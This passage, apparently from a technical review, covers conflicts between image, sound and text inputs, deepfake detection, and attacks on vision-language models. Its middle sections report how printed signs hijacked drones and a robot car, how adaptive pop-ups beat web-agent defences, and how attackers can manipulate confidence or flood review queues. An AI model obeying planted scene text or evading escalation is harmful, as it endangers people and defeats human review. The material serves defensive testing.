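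The paper describes the labelling rule in two ways. According to the appendix, annotators chose abstention if the channels pointed to different subjects and the evidence conflicted, which would cover nearly all of these items. According to the main text, they chose the option that more channels supported than any other, and abstained if there was a tie. In the dog example, trains and rain have no young, so neither supports a listed option, and "puppy" wins with the support of a single channel. The labels fit the second rule much better.

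Even the second rule does not fully explain them. If the researchers had chosen the three wrong options independently of the replacements, each replaced channel would match one of those options in 3 of 26 cases, or about 12%. In about 22% of items, at least one of two replaced channels would support a rival option, leaving the original answer without a clear lead. The annotators chose abstention far less often than that. Such rivals do occur; in the car item, the text about bells evidently supported Italy. The paper does not explain why they seem so rare among the labels.

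An operator would probably not count abstention as an error on most of these items. Suppose the courier's photograph shows the parcel on the doorstep, the delivery note records it as left with a neighbour, and the driver says in a voice message that it is back at the depot. At least two of the three are wrong, and nothing in them shows which one to trust. If a form listed only "doorstep" of these three locations, the photograph would be no more reliable.

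The researchers' follow-up test suggests that the list of options helps a lot. They gave two versions of Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, the same questions without options. With two channels replaced, accuracy was about 6%, compared with about 66% with options. Some responses counted as wrong may have been sensible refusals, since the scoring still required an answer.

The ranking depends on which answer is labelled correct. If abstention were correct for every item with two replaced channels, the gap for Gemini 2.5 in that row would grow from 18.8 to 80.0 points, and its ACE would rise to 31.2. Gemini 2.5 would drop from first place to fifth, and Gemini 2.0 would lead with an ACE of 24.5. Step-by-step reasoning would then make Gemini 2.0 worse, raising its ACE to 32.8.

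Geng (2026), in *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, shows the same sensitivity in a simulation where each channel is a positive or negative number pointing to one of two answers. Two of the simulated faults leave one number positive, one negative and one near zero, so no method can do better than chance on either. The scoring rewards abstention for one of these faults and penalises it for the other. Under this scoring, a rule that abstains on unresolved conflicts beats a majority vote by 0.48 to 0.25, on a scale where a correct decision earns 1 and an error loses 1, before small deductions. If every abstention counts as an error, the majority vote scores higher. Geng warns that any comparison has to state how it scores abstention.

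### Newer models and the pull of the picture

The OMD-Bench paper acknowledges other limits. The benchmark replaces whole channels, whereas real conflicts are often partial, such as a soundtrack that drifts out of sync. The multiple-choice format inflates accuracy, so the paper describes its results as upper bounds. All ten models date from before 2026, and one, GPT-4o-mini, received a written description instead of the sound.

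*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released this year. Each of the test's 1,000 items combines a picture, a sound and a sentence, each about a different subject. The model has to choose which of three options best describes the item's main subject, and each option matches either the picture, the sound or the sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture's option in 72% of items and the sentence's in only 7%. Eight of the ten models chose the picture's option more than half the time.

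Text dominance therefore does not carry over to this newer model in this test. The material may partly explain the difference, because Yan and colleagues used single sentences such as "the bird is squawking" instead of narrative passages. Models also differ, since Qwen3-Omni followed the text in 52% of items even with these sentences. Each of the ten models followed the sound in fewer than 21% of items. With only text and sound, every model followed the text more often. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) found a similar preference for text in six models that process speech. When the text conflicted with what the voice conveyed, such as the speaker's emotion or identity, the models followed the text in 78% of cases on average.

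Yan and colleagues gave the models no way to abstain. In *Tri-PvP*, published in September, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked open questions, so a model could point out the conflict in its own words. They tested five models, including MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Google's small open model Gemma 4 E4B, both from 2026. In all 8,000 items, the picture, sound and text indicate three different answers, and the design gives no reason to trust one more than another. *Tri-PvP* therefore treats a response as appropriate if it acknowledges the conflict, declines to answer, or reports all three answers without choosing. OMD-Bench would usually mark these responses as errors when one channel was intact.

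The newer models rarely responded that way. Across four kinds of conflict, the highest rate was 13.6% for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 7.2% for Gemma 4. The older Qwen2.5-Omni reached 60.1% in one kind, so newer models are not necessarily better at this. In most combinations of model and conflict, the most common response was to follow the picture. Neither this test nor that of Yan and colleagues reports confidence, so they do not show whether newer models are still overconfident when inputs conflict.

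Piao and colleagues also found that which channel a model follows depends on the form of the evidence. They varied whether the picture was a photograph or an image of a written sentence, and whether the sound was a natural recording or a spoken claim. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound in 0.9% of items if the sound was a recording, such as a dog barking, and in 25.4% if it was a spoken claim. Order also mattered: when all three channels consisted of statements, Gemma 4 followed the picture in 75.9% of items if the picture came first and in 17.4% if it came second. Testers should therefore vary the order of the channels in a drill, or they may mistake an effect of position for a preference for pictures.

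### Checking the channels before the answer

Checking for conflict requires establishing what each channel supports separately first, because when a model receives the channels together, one can change how it describes another. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* includes a case where a model described a sound in terms of the beach scene in the accompanying picture.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) also reports that retraining helped only partly. On 67 of 260 conflicting items, the original model followed the picture and the retrained model followed the sound, but on others both models followed the picture.

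*Omni-Woodpecker* (2026) gets separate readings by running the model four times, on the full input, the sound alone, the video alone and the question alone. The question-only run shows which answers the model would give from general knowledge. The method then looks for cases where the full input and another channel support the same answer, but the channel the question asks about supports a different one, and uses this comparison to correct the model's answer. A fallback could use the same comparison to trigger an escalation, but it would need four runs per question.

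The check also has to take the question into account, because some conflicts have a right answer. If someone asks what can be heard in a clip, the answer depends on the sound, whatever the picture shows. When Chen and colleagues swapped soundtracks and asked about the sound, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right in only a few per cent of cases, although the soundtrack contained the evidence. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) includes other conflicts that a careful viewer can resolve, such as a video that shows what set off an event while a voice blames something that is not in the video. Across the whole test, which also includes questions without a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and people 89%. Escalating every disagreement would send many such cases to people needlessly, so designers should decide in advance which channel counts as evidence for each kind of question.

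Where no channel has priority, agreement between two of them is useful only if they are independent. A caption that software generated from the soundtrack will repeat the soundtrack's errors, and a majority rule could then reject a correct picture. If the channels are independent, the system may not always need all three. The rule in Geng's simulation starts with two channels and requests the third only if they disagree or one of them is weak. It requested the third in 64% of cases and made exactly the same final decisions as a rule that always requested it. It answered 59% of cases, and 92% of those answers were correct. These results come from simulated scores, and a real system would first have to turn its media into scores that are as easy to compare.

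If the conflict remains, the program should withhold the answer and send the reviewer the original media and what the system read in each channel. It should not use the model's confidence or a list of options to resolve the conflict. Testers also need control items in which the channels differ harmlessly. For example, a scene can contain a train, rain and a barking dog. A check that compared only the subjects of the channels would escalate this scene, even if the question was about the colour of the train.

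## Signs and pictures altered to mislead a model

The conflicts in OMD-Bench came from swapping material at random. An attacker chooses the fault and can keep trying until something works. With pictures, attackers mostly do one of two things. They change the pixels slightly so that a model computes a different answer, or they put readable words into the scene that a model takes as a label or an instruction. (Wholly synthetic video is a separate problem.)

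### Altered pixels and planted words

An image classifier uses the values of many thousands of pixels to compute a score for each of a fixed set of categories, then picks the category with the highest score. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large shift in the scores if their effects are all in the same direction. Random noise seldom causes such a shift, because its effects mostly cancel out.

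Researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, write the limit as:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and γ is the largest change allowed. Under one common measure of the change, no pixel may change by more than γ. The attack succeeds if any picture within the limit produces a wrong answer. In the street, an attacker cannot control every pixel that a camera records, so physical attacks often limit the computed pattern to a printed patch, which may be plainly visible.

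Words planted in a scene can mislead vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, because these models can read. Writing on a wall reaches the model through the same camera as the rest of the scene, and nothing in the picture shows whether the operator approves of it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls this kind of attack typographic or visual prompt injection. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tested a household robot with printed stickers, reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26% on a benchmark called SCAM.

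### Printed signs for drones and a robot car

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* ("Command Hijacking against Embodied AI"), tested how planted words affect models that steer machines. They assumed an attacker who can put a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the machine or its software. The attacker knows the task and the model's standing instructions, and can try out signs on the model beforehand. A computer search chose each sign's wording and colours.

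Three of the tasks used signs added digitally to simulated scenes or existing road photographs. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the sign was on the crowded one. The second used DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a model with a series of questions about the road before choosing an action, such as braking for pedestrians. In the third, a drone using the CloudTrack system searched for a police car, and the sign was on an ordinary car.

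For the fourth task, the researchers printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robot car. A second vehicle blocked the car's way, so the model should have ordered a stop. The researchers put the sign either on that vehicle or to the side, and varied the lighting and positions.

The table shows the share of pictures for which the model chose the attacker's answer. For the first three tasks, it covers only pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

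| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the signs caused only part of its errors. Both models are now old. The robot-car figures appear to count the commands that the models gave for photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The paper's introduction gives a peak rate of 95.5% for the police-car search, but the highest rate for that task in the results tables is 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled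 robots* (2026) repeats the 95.5% figure.

In another simulation, the drone flew where the model chose. It landed on the clear roof in every run without a sign, but when a sign labelled the roof with debris as safe, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its view of the roofs kept changing during the approach.

A fallback that relies on the model noticing danger may fail, because a model can notice the danger and still choose an unsafe action. In its explanation for one robot-car example, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and warned that driving forward could cause a collision. It then told the car to proceed because it took the sign to mean that this was safe.

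For comparison, Burbano and colleagues tried a computed pixel patch in the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning made the patches less effective. However, the test used a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, and only one patch method, so it does not show that patches are generally weaker than signs. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a newer attack, TRAP, which uses patches to hijack this kind of reasoning in robot models and was tested both physically and in simulation.

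### Defences against planted signs

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but tested none. Filters could check for instructions in the picture or in the model's output. Developers could train models to disregard planted text. Existing methods that can prove a model's answer is safe from patches might also extend to signs.

Removing all text from the picture would also remove the sign a road worker holds up to stop traffic. Checking who wrote an instruction can work in a household, where the system knows whose orders to accept, but not on a public street. The researchers conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its own physical state, surroundings and mission.

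For the robot car, a distance sensor could block any command to drive into an obstacle, whatever the model reads on a sign. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a similar idea on sensor data from jet engines, using an agent that schedules maintenance from forecasts of each engine's remaining life. Remaining life should not rise, and it should fall by no more than one flight cycle per cycle, so a separate program escalates any forecast that breaks this rule. When the program used a simpler range check instead, an attacker who knew its thresholds and tried to stay undetected could distort decisions about healthy engines in 52.9% of cases. With the new check, this fell to 4.6%. Many questions about pictures, such as whether a car belongs to the police, have no physical rule to check against.

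### The average and the worst case

Tests of random damage measure average accuracy, which can be high even when an attacker would often succeed. In an invented example, testers alter each of 1,000 photographs of road signs in 20 ways, with different patterns of dirt and glare. The model misreads 400 of the 20,000 altered pictures, so its average accuracy is 98%. If those 400 errors fall on 400 different photographs, an attacker who can find the right alteration for each one will succeed on 40% of the photographs. Worst-case accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct only if the model reads every version correctly, is then 60%.

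Nobody can try every alteration, so the measured worst case depends on how hard the testers search. On the rooftop pictures used to design the signs, an older method of planting text, SceneTAP, fooled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. The CHAI signs fooled it 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. A tester who had used only SceneTAP would have called the model fairly safe. A failed attack doesn't prove safety in the way that a successful one proves a weakness, because the attack may simply have been poor.

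Testers can also overstate the danger by giving the attacker too much information. When Burbano and colleagues tuned a separate sign to each rooftop picture, the attack's success rate rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. A drill should therefore let the attacker prepare with only the views that a real attacker could get, then test the attack on other views.

### Attackers who know the defence

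Researchers learned to test defences against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, after variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated published defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this history through papers by Carlini and Wagner (2017), Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020).

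Nasr and colleagues found that developers of defences for language models had largely stopped testing them against attacks adapted to each defence. They adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12. Two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt stopped all but about 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

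In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested visual attacks on AI agents that operate websites from screenshots. They put ordinary-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Clicking a pop-up's button started a download or led to a fake login page or permission request. A fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. An adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, though not its internal values, and had up to ten attempts to improve each page.

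SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, appeared most effective against the fixed attack. With it, agents given both screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields completed the harmful action in 15.9% of runs, compared with 89.3% without a defence. Against the adaptive attacker, the rate rose to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. Across all the defences, the adaptive attacker succeeded in about 92% of runs.

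Most of the other defences had barely reduced the fixed attack either, because its pop-ups hid their purpose. Several of these defences had almost entirely stopped an older attack that used openly malicious pop-ups. The agents in the main test all ran on one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but an attacker can tune pages against one model and use them on another: pages tuned against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other models, in 84–95% of runs on average.

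Zhang and colleagues then retrained a different detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. It stopped every attack in the fixed set, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that saw only the screenshot and to 76.7% for the others. They do not report testing the retrained detector against the adaptive attacker, so its perfect score is the kind of result Nasr and colleagues warn about.

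### Attacks that avoid escalation

If a system can escalate to a person, an attacker can target the decision to escalate as well as the answer. *Playing it Safe* (2019) gave an early account of this harder task, in which the attacker must make a classifier give a wrong answer and also keep it from abstaining.

If escalation depends on a confidence score, an attacker can target the score. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made small pixel changes to pictures, including some of German traffic signs. These changes raised or lowered a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. The attacks were highly effective on the two types of classifier they tested, and the defences they tried had serious limitations.

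They also worked out the worst possible result. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten kinds of road sign and gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right. The attacker raises its confidence in the 50 wrong answers to 100% and lowers its confidence in the 950 correct ones to just over 10%, about the lowest that the winning option can have among ten. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is then about:

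0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.905

In general, the limit is 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of categories. Accuracy is still 95%, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the problem. But with a threshold of 90%, the system would act on all 50 wrong answers and send all 950 correct ones to people. Real attacks may not reach this limit, but even a partial shift can make a threshold useless.

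An attacker who plants a sign may not need to tamper with the score, because a model that accepts the sign as evidence has no basis for lowering it. If asked to check its own reasoning, the model may only repeat the sign's message. The trigger should therefore include an input the sign cannot affect, such as the robot car's distance sensor.

### Attacks that fill the queue

The opposite attack causes needless escalations. Montreuil and colleagues studied systems that assign each case to a model or to one of several experts, and warned that altered inputs can overload the experts or send cases to the wrong one. An expert paid by the case might have an accomplice who directs extra cases to them.

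Suppose reviewers can decide 100 cases a day, and 100 genuine cases reach them. An attacker adds 300 pictures altered to look doubtful. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they will get to only about 25 of the genuine ones. If the system's own answers stand when time runs out, the attacker can slip a harmful item in with the other 75. If the safe default is to stop, the attacker has stopped most of the work without causing one wrong answer. (Queues can also overflow without an attacker, as they did for robotaxis in a city blackout.)

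Limiting escalations per sender helps when one account uploads all the pictures, but it would not help with a confusing sign beside a road, because every passing car would send its own request. Staff would have to group those requests by location and handle them together. Attackers can also try to slow a system's response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for longer. Such a robot needs a deadline after which the safe default takes over.

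A low false-alarm rate in normal use does not protect against an attacker who tries to force escalations. Arunkumar and colleagues let the operator set the expected share of clean readings that their program will escalate. With a target of 5%, it escalated 2.7%. That target depends on new readings resembling the clean ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can break that assumption, so the researchers count forced escalation as a separate attack goal.

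An oversensitive detector can fill the queue with false alarms on its own. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, the retrained WARD-2B would raise about 389 false alarms for each real one, even at the lower of its two false-alarm rates.

### Measures for each kind of attack

A drill should run both attacks at the same threshold, because changing the threshold to resist one usually helps the other.

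| What to report | Attack aimed at a confident wrong answer | Attack aimed at needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Main rate | Attacked items on which the system acted wrongly without review | Attacked items sent to people although the system could have decided them correctly |
| Comparison | The same items unaltered | The same items unaltered, plus harmless signs or pop-ups |
| Further detail | Confidence in the wrong answers, and how far the action had gone before any alarm | Longest queue, waiting times, and genuine cases not reviewed in time |
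| Attacker's effort | Knowledge of the defence and number of attempts | The same, plus the number of altered items needed to fill the queue |

A drill should also report coverage under attack, because selective risk may fall when an attacker forces nearly everything into the queue.

An alarm can come too late, so it matters how far the action had gone. When SnapGuard protected the screenshot-only agents from the fixed attack, 76.7% of the runs with a fake login or permission page still reached that page, but the alarm stopped all of them before the agent could type or click there. The downloads needed only one click on the original pop-up. They were the only harmful actions that agents completed in that test, and they occurred in 24.3% of all runs. Actions that nobody can undo therefore have to be checked before the agent clicks.

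## Faked video judged by detectors, by people and by both

A deepfake is a video, picture or sound recording in which software has replaced somebody's face or voice, or generated the whole scene. It can deceive both the people who rely on it and the software that screens it. The usual first check is a detector, a program that scores how likely a clip is to be fake, and the usual fallback is a person. Two studies from 2026 compared the two, and people clearly beat the detectors in one but missed almost half of the fakes in the other.

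### People and detectors on phone footage

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), a Northwestern University study, tested 200 people and 95 detectors. Half of the people judged clips from DF40, a standard benchmark of YouTube footage in which most speakers face the camera. The other half judged clips from CharadesDF, a dataset the researchers made for the study. They paid 100 people to film themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking from a mug or walking around a room, and made 500 fakes from the recordings with FaceFusion, a public face-swapping program that requires no coding.

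Each person rated 60 clips of around 30 seconds on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic". Half of the clips in each set were fake, so guessing would get 50% right. People averaged 74.3% on DF40 and 78.4% on the phone clips. Detectors averaged 61.0% on DF40 and 53.7% on the phone clips. Detectors varied widely on DF40, so an operator who picked a good one would have done much better than the average, but nearly all were close to chance on the phone clips.

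The researchers then pooled the judgements. They averaged the people's scores for each clip and, separately, the detectors' scores, giving more weight to judges who had done well on the other clips. The combined score is the plain average of the two:

S = (P + D) ÷ 2

P is the people's pooled probability that the clip is fake, and D is the detectors'. On average, six people rated each clip. A clip counts as fake if S is above 0.5. An error counts as high-confidence if the score is more than 0.7 away from the true value, which is 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a real one.

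| Judge | DF40, correct | DF40, high-confidence errors | Phone clips, correct | Phone clips, high-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 17.1% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 27.9% | 53.7% | 31.7% |
| Pooled people | 89.0% | 1.9% | 92.8% | 1.0% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 0.1% | 60.7% | 0.9% |
| People and detectors | 94.1% | 0% | 92.4% | 0% |

On DF40, people and detectors together did better than either group alone. On the phone clips, adding 95 detectors to the pooled human judgments did not measurably change accuracy (the 0.4-point drop is well within the margin of error). Most of the improvement there came from asking six people instead of one.

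High-confidence errors disappeared partly because averaging pulls scores towards the middle, where a wrong answer no longer counts as high-confidence. The five ratings became scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so someone who called a fake "likely authentic" was 0.75 away from the truth. Every wrong answer from a single person, except "unsure", therefore counted as high-confidence. The pooled detectors misjudged 39% of the phone clips, yet under 1% of their answers were high-confidence errors. People and detectors together still misjudged 5.9% of the DF40 clips and 7.6% of the phone clips. Those mistakes had less extreme scores, which is useful if the operator escalates clips with scores near 0.5 instead of acting on them.

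### Errors that differ and errors that coincide

Pooling judgments helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers judge the same ten clips and each gets two wrong. If no two reviewers get the same clip wrong, a majority vote gets all ten right, because two correct reviewers outvote the mistaken one. If all three get the same two clips wrong, the vote gets eight right, the same as each reviewer alone, and adding more reviewers who make the same mistakes would not improve it.

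Postiglione and colleagues report that no clip produced a high-confidence error from both the pooled people and the pooled detectors. This is weak evidence, because such errors were rare. On the phone clips the people made eight and the detectors seven. Even if the two sets of errors were unrelated, there would be only about a 7% chance that any clip appeared in both. (The published rates fit 779 clips, the number in which software could find a face, so the pooled results may leave out clips where the face was hardest to see.)

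The direction of the errors is better evidence. On the phone clips, the people made eight errors, all fakes that they took for real, while the detectors made seven, all real clips that they scored as fake. On DF40, 14 of the people's 19 errors were also fakes that they took for real.

The participants rated the clips without seeing any detector's score. In a working system, the reviewer often sees the score first, and automation bias can then lead the reviewer to repeat the detector's errors.

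### Speakers generated from nothing

The second study, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), used newer fakes. Its dataset has 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking in public, for example in a studio interview or at a podium, and 2,420 matching fakes generated with seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. These models generate the whole scene, whereas face-swapping software alters an existing recording. Some fakes were generated from a written description and others from the first frame of the real video.

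The researchers tested nine published detectors and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance, as a percentage, that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The best detector on DF26, GenD-PE, scored 69.7, compared with 89.9 on *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a set of face swaps and animated faces published about a year earlier. The best detector on *Celeb-DF++* scored 94.3 on that set and 49.8 on DF26.

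AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks fake clips above real ones. An operator also has to choose a threshold score above which a clip counts as fake, and a detector that ranks clips well can still have a badly placed threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) found this repeatedly when testing 36 detectors and general-purpose models on images at their default thresholds.

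For the comparison with people, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. They identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, which the paper calls barely above chance. (Its breakdown by generator adds up to 51.1%, a negligible difference.) But they also recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so they called only 24.0% of real clips fake. Someone who guessed at random and said "fake" that rarely would catch only 24% of the fakes. The volunteers' average accuracy across real and fake clips was 64.3%, which is poor but better than chance.

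The results also vary greatly by generator:

| Source of the clip | People answered "fake" | GenD-PE, AUROC | Range of the nine detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5 | 13.6–66.5 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3 | 29.0–88.3 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6 | 21.3–76.6 |
| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 33.6% | 66.1 | 61.3–87.7 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 81.5 | 61.1–83.8 |
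| Real video | 24.0% | – | – |

People called the LTX clips fake about as often as they called real video fake, so they evidently saw no difference. All nine detectors did better than chance on those clips. People caught three quarters of the Grok Imagine fakes, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on them, meaning they usually rated real clips as more suspicious than the fakes.

People and detectors therefore make different errors here too, and pooling their judgements might help, but Shykula and colleagues report no pooled result. Their table shows a risk in the procedure that Postiglione and colleagues recommend, in which detectors screen everything first and people review only the uncertain or high-stakes cases. In the Northwestern test, both people and detectors judged every clip. If a detector screens the clips first and gives Grok's fakes lower scores than real video, those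 fakes may never reach the people who would have recognised them.

Retraining a detector on newer fakes helps only in part. Retraining GenD-PE on clips from one recent open model raised its AUROC from 66.5 to 96.8 for Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 for Veo 3.1. But its AUROC fell from 86.5 to 67.0 for the LTX clips made from a first frame, which people could not recognise. Retraining on clips from a second model left the average almost unchanged, and retraining on clips from a third lowered it.

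### Why people did better in one study

Part of the gap comes from a difference in scoring. The Northwestern figures of 74–78% cover real and fake clips together, so the comparable figure for DF26 is 64.3%, not 52.6%.

The studies also differed in their participants and tasks. The Northwestern participants were paid Americans who watched clips of around 30 seconds, while the DF26 volunteers watched silent five-second clips, which they could replay. These differences probably explain little of the remaining gap, because the DF26 volunteers also judged clips from Celeb-DF++ under the same conditions and averaged 75.0%, much like the Northwestern participants on DF40. Celeb-DF++ includes seven of the ten faking methods in the Northwestern sample of DF40, so the two collections have much in common.

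The main difference between the two studies is therefore the fakes. Swapping a face onto moving footage can leave visible faults where the new face meets the old head, and a fully generated scene has no such join. People recognised the real clips in DF26 about as often as those in Celeb-DF++, so the real clips in DF26 were not unusually confusing. Longer clips with sound might still have exposed more of the generated speakers, but neither study tested this.

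Both studies found that research detectors trained on older fakes do badly on material unlike their training data. Commercial detectors may do better. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media. The paid tools generally did better than the free ones, but none did well.

### A reviewer who sees only the clip

Sending a clip to one human reviewer adds little if the reviewer sees only the video itself and the fake comes from a good recent generator. Suppose 10 clips in 1,000 are fake and the reviewer performs as the volunteers did on DF26. The reviewer will catch about 5 of the fakes and call about 238 real clips fake, so only about one in 46 of the clips they flag will be fake.

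Adding reviewers can make detection worse. If five people judge an LTX clip made from a first frame independently, and each has a 25.2% chance of calling it fake, the majority will call it fake only about 11% of the time. Majority voting amplifies individual tendencies, and here most people take the clip for real.

It is also hard to identify better reviewers by asking about their confidence or experience. In the Northwestern study, neither confidence before the test nor familiarity with deepfakes predicted accuracy. Confidence in a particular answer was more informative. On the phone clips, people's confidence averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, compared with 82% and 80% for detectors. When a reviewer is unsure about a clip, that is therefore a useful reason to check it further. A judgement that a clip is real is less reliable than the reviewer's confidence suggests,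 since both people and detectors were overconfident when they judged clips authentic.

### Compression and noise

Ordinary damage such as compression or blurring makes detection harder because it can remove the traces of faking, which are often faint. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this problem. The final test had 1,000 face images, half of them fake, which the organisers had damaged with noise, blur, compression and less common faults. Even among the leading entries, AUROC fell from 91.7 for the winning team to 76.2 for the seventh, although the teams knew that the images would be damaged.

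One of the top teams scored 92.3 on an earlier test set and 86.9 on the final one, which added another way of faking and two more kinds of damage. The winner's score fell by only half a point. The organisers published no scores for undamaged versions of the images, so the competition does not show how much of the difficulty came from the damage. The Northwestern study offers some evidence. In both of its sets, detectors were more accurate on clips with less noise, while people were more accurate on such clips only in DF40.

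Damage can also stop a detector before it looks for signs of faking. One team in the competition reported that its software failed to locate the face in 15% of extremely damaged images. Repair steps cut this to 1.8%, but one of them used a program that restores faces, and such programs fill in plausible detail that the camera never recorded. A reviewer should therefore see the file as it arrived as well as any repaired version.

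An attacker can degrade a faked video on purpose, and Hopf and colleagues cite earlier work in which this defeated detectors. But blur alone is not suspicious, because messaging services and social platforms routinely shrink and compress uploads.

### Evidence from outside the clip

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source video detectors on suspicious media collected in 2024, which users had flagged on social media or sent to TrueMedia.org, a checking service. The detectors' AUROC was about half what it had been on older benchmarks. To label the items, the researchers examined them for visible faults and also looked beyond the clips, searching for original sources, comparing excerpts with full-length recordings and reading published fact-checks. When a colleague rechecked 243 of the videos, the new real-or-fake label differed from the original in 2.1% of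 cases.

Those figures show that trained people with outside evidence reach consistent answers, but not that the answers are correct. The labellers could answer "unknown", and the team left those items out. A working reviewer needs the same option, because some clips have no traceable source.

Outside evidence helps for the same reason that pooling does: its errors are different. A generator good enough to fool a detector and a reviewer has no effect on a recording made by somebody else. For a doubtful clip, a reviewer should have:

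- the original file, and the name of whoever recorded it. This copy has suffered the least compression, and the person who filmed it can supply the minutes before and after the excerpt.
- any provenance record, meaning information attached to the file about the camera, editing software or AI system that produced it.
- other footage of the same event, preferably from someone with no connection to the sender.
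- a way to call back by a separate route, for example on a telephone number from the company's own directory. A number in the suspicious message may lead straight to the attacker.

The evidence available for checking a video depends on the scene. Several cameras usually film a minister's statement to the press, so a fake like those in DF26 may be easy to check against other footage even if it is hard to recognise by eye. When somebody is filmed alone in a kitchen, as in CharadesDF, there may be no other recording, and the reviewer then depends on the original file and the people involved.

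Calling back makes sense because the attacker would also have to control the second route. But none of these studies measured how often a call back exposes a fake, how often nobody answers, or how often staff skip it when a request seems urgent. An organisation can find out by sending staff a faked request as a drill and recording whether they call the right number before acting.

### How often provenance records survive

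Content Credentials, the main standard for provenance records, attaches tamper-evident information to a file so that software can read it later. Goldman (2025) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones support the standard, and also reports privacy objections. A record made by the camera can support a claim that footage is real, but a record from an AI generator identifies a fake only if the fake's maker left the record in place.

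Provenance records are often lost before a video reaches the viewer. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this. Saving a file can also remove the record. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept it, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

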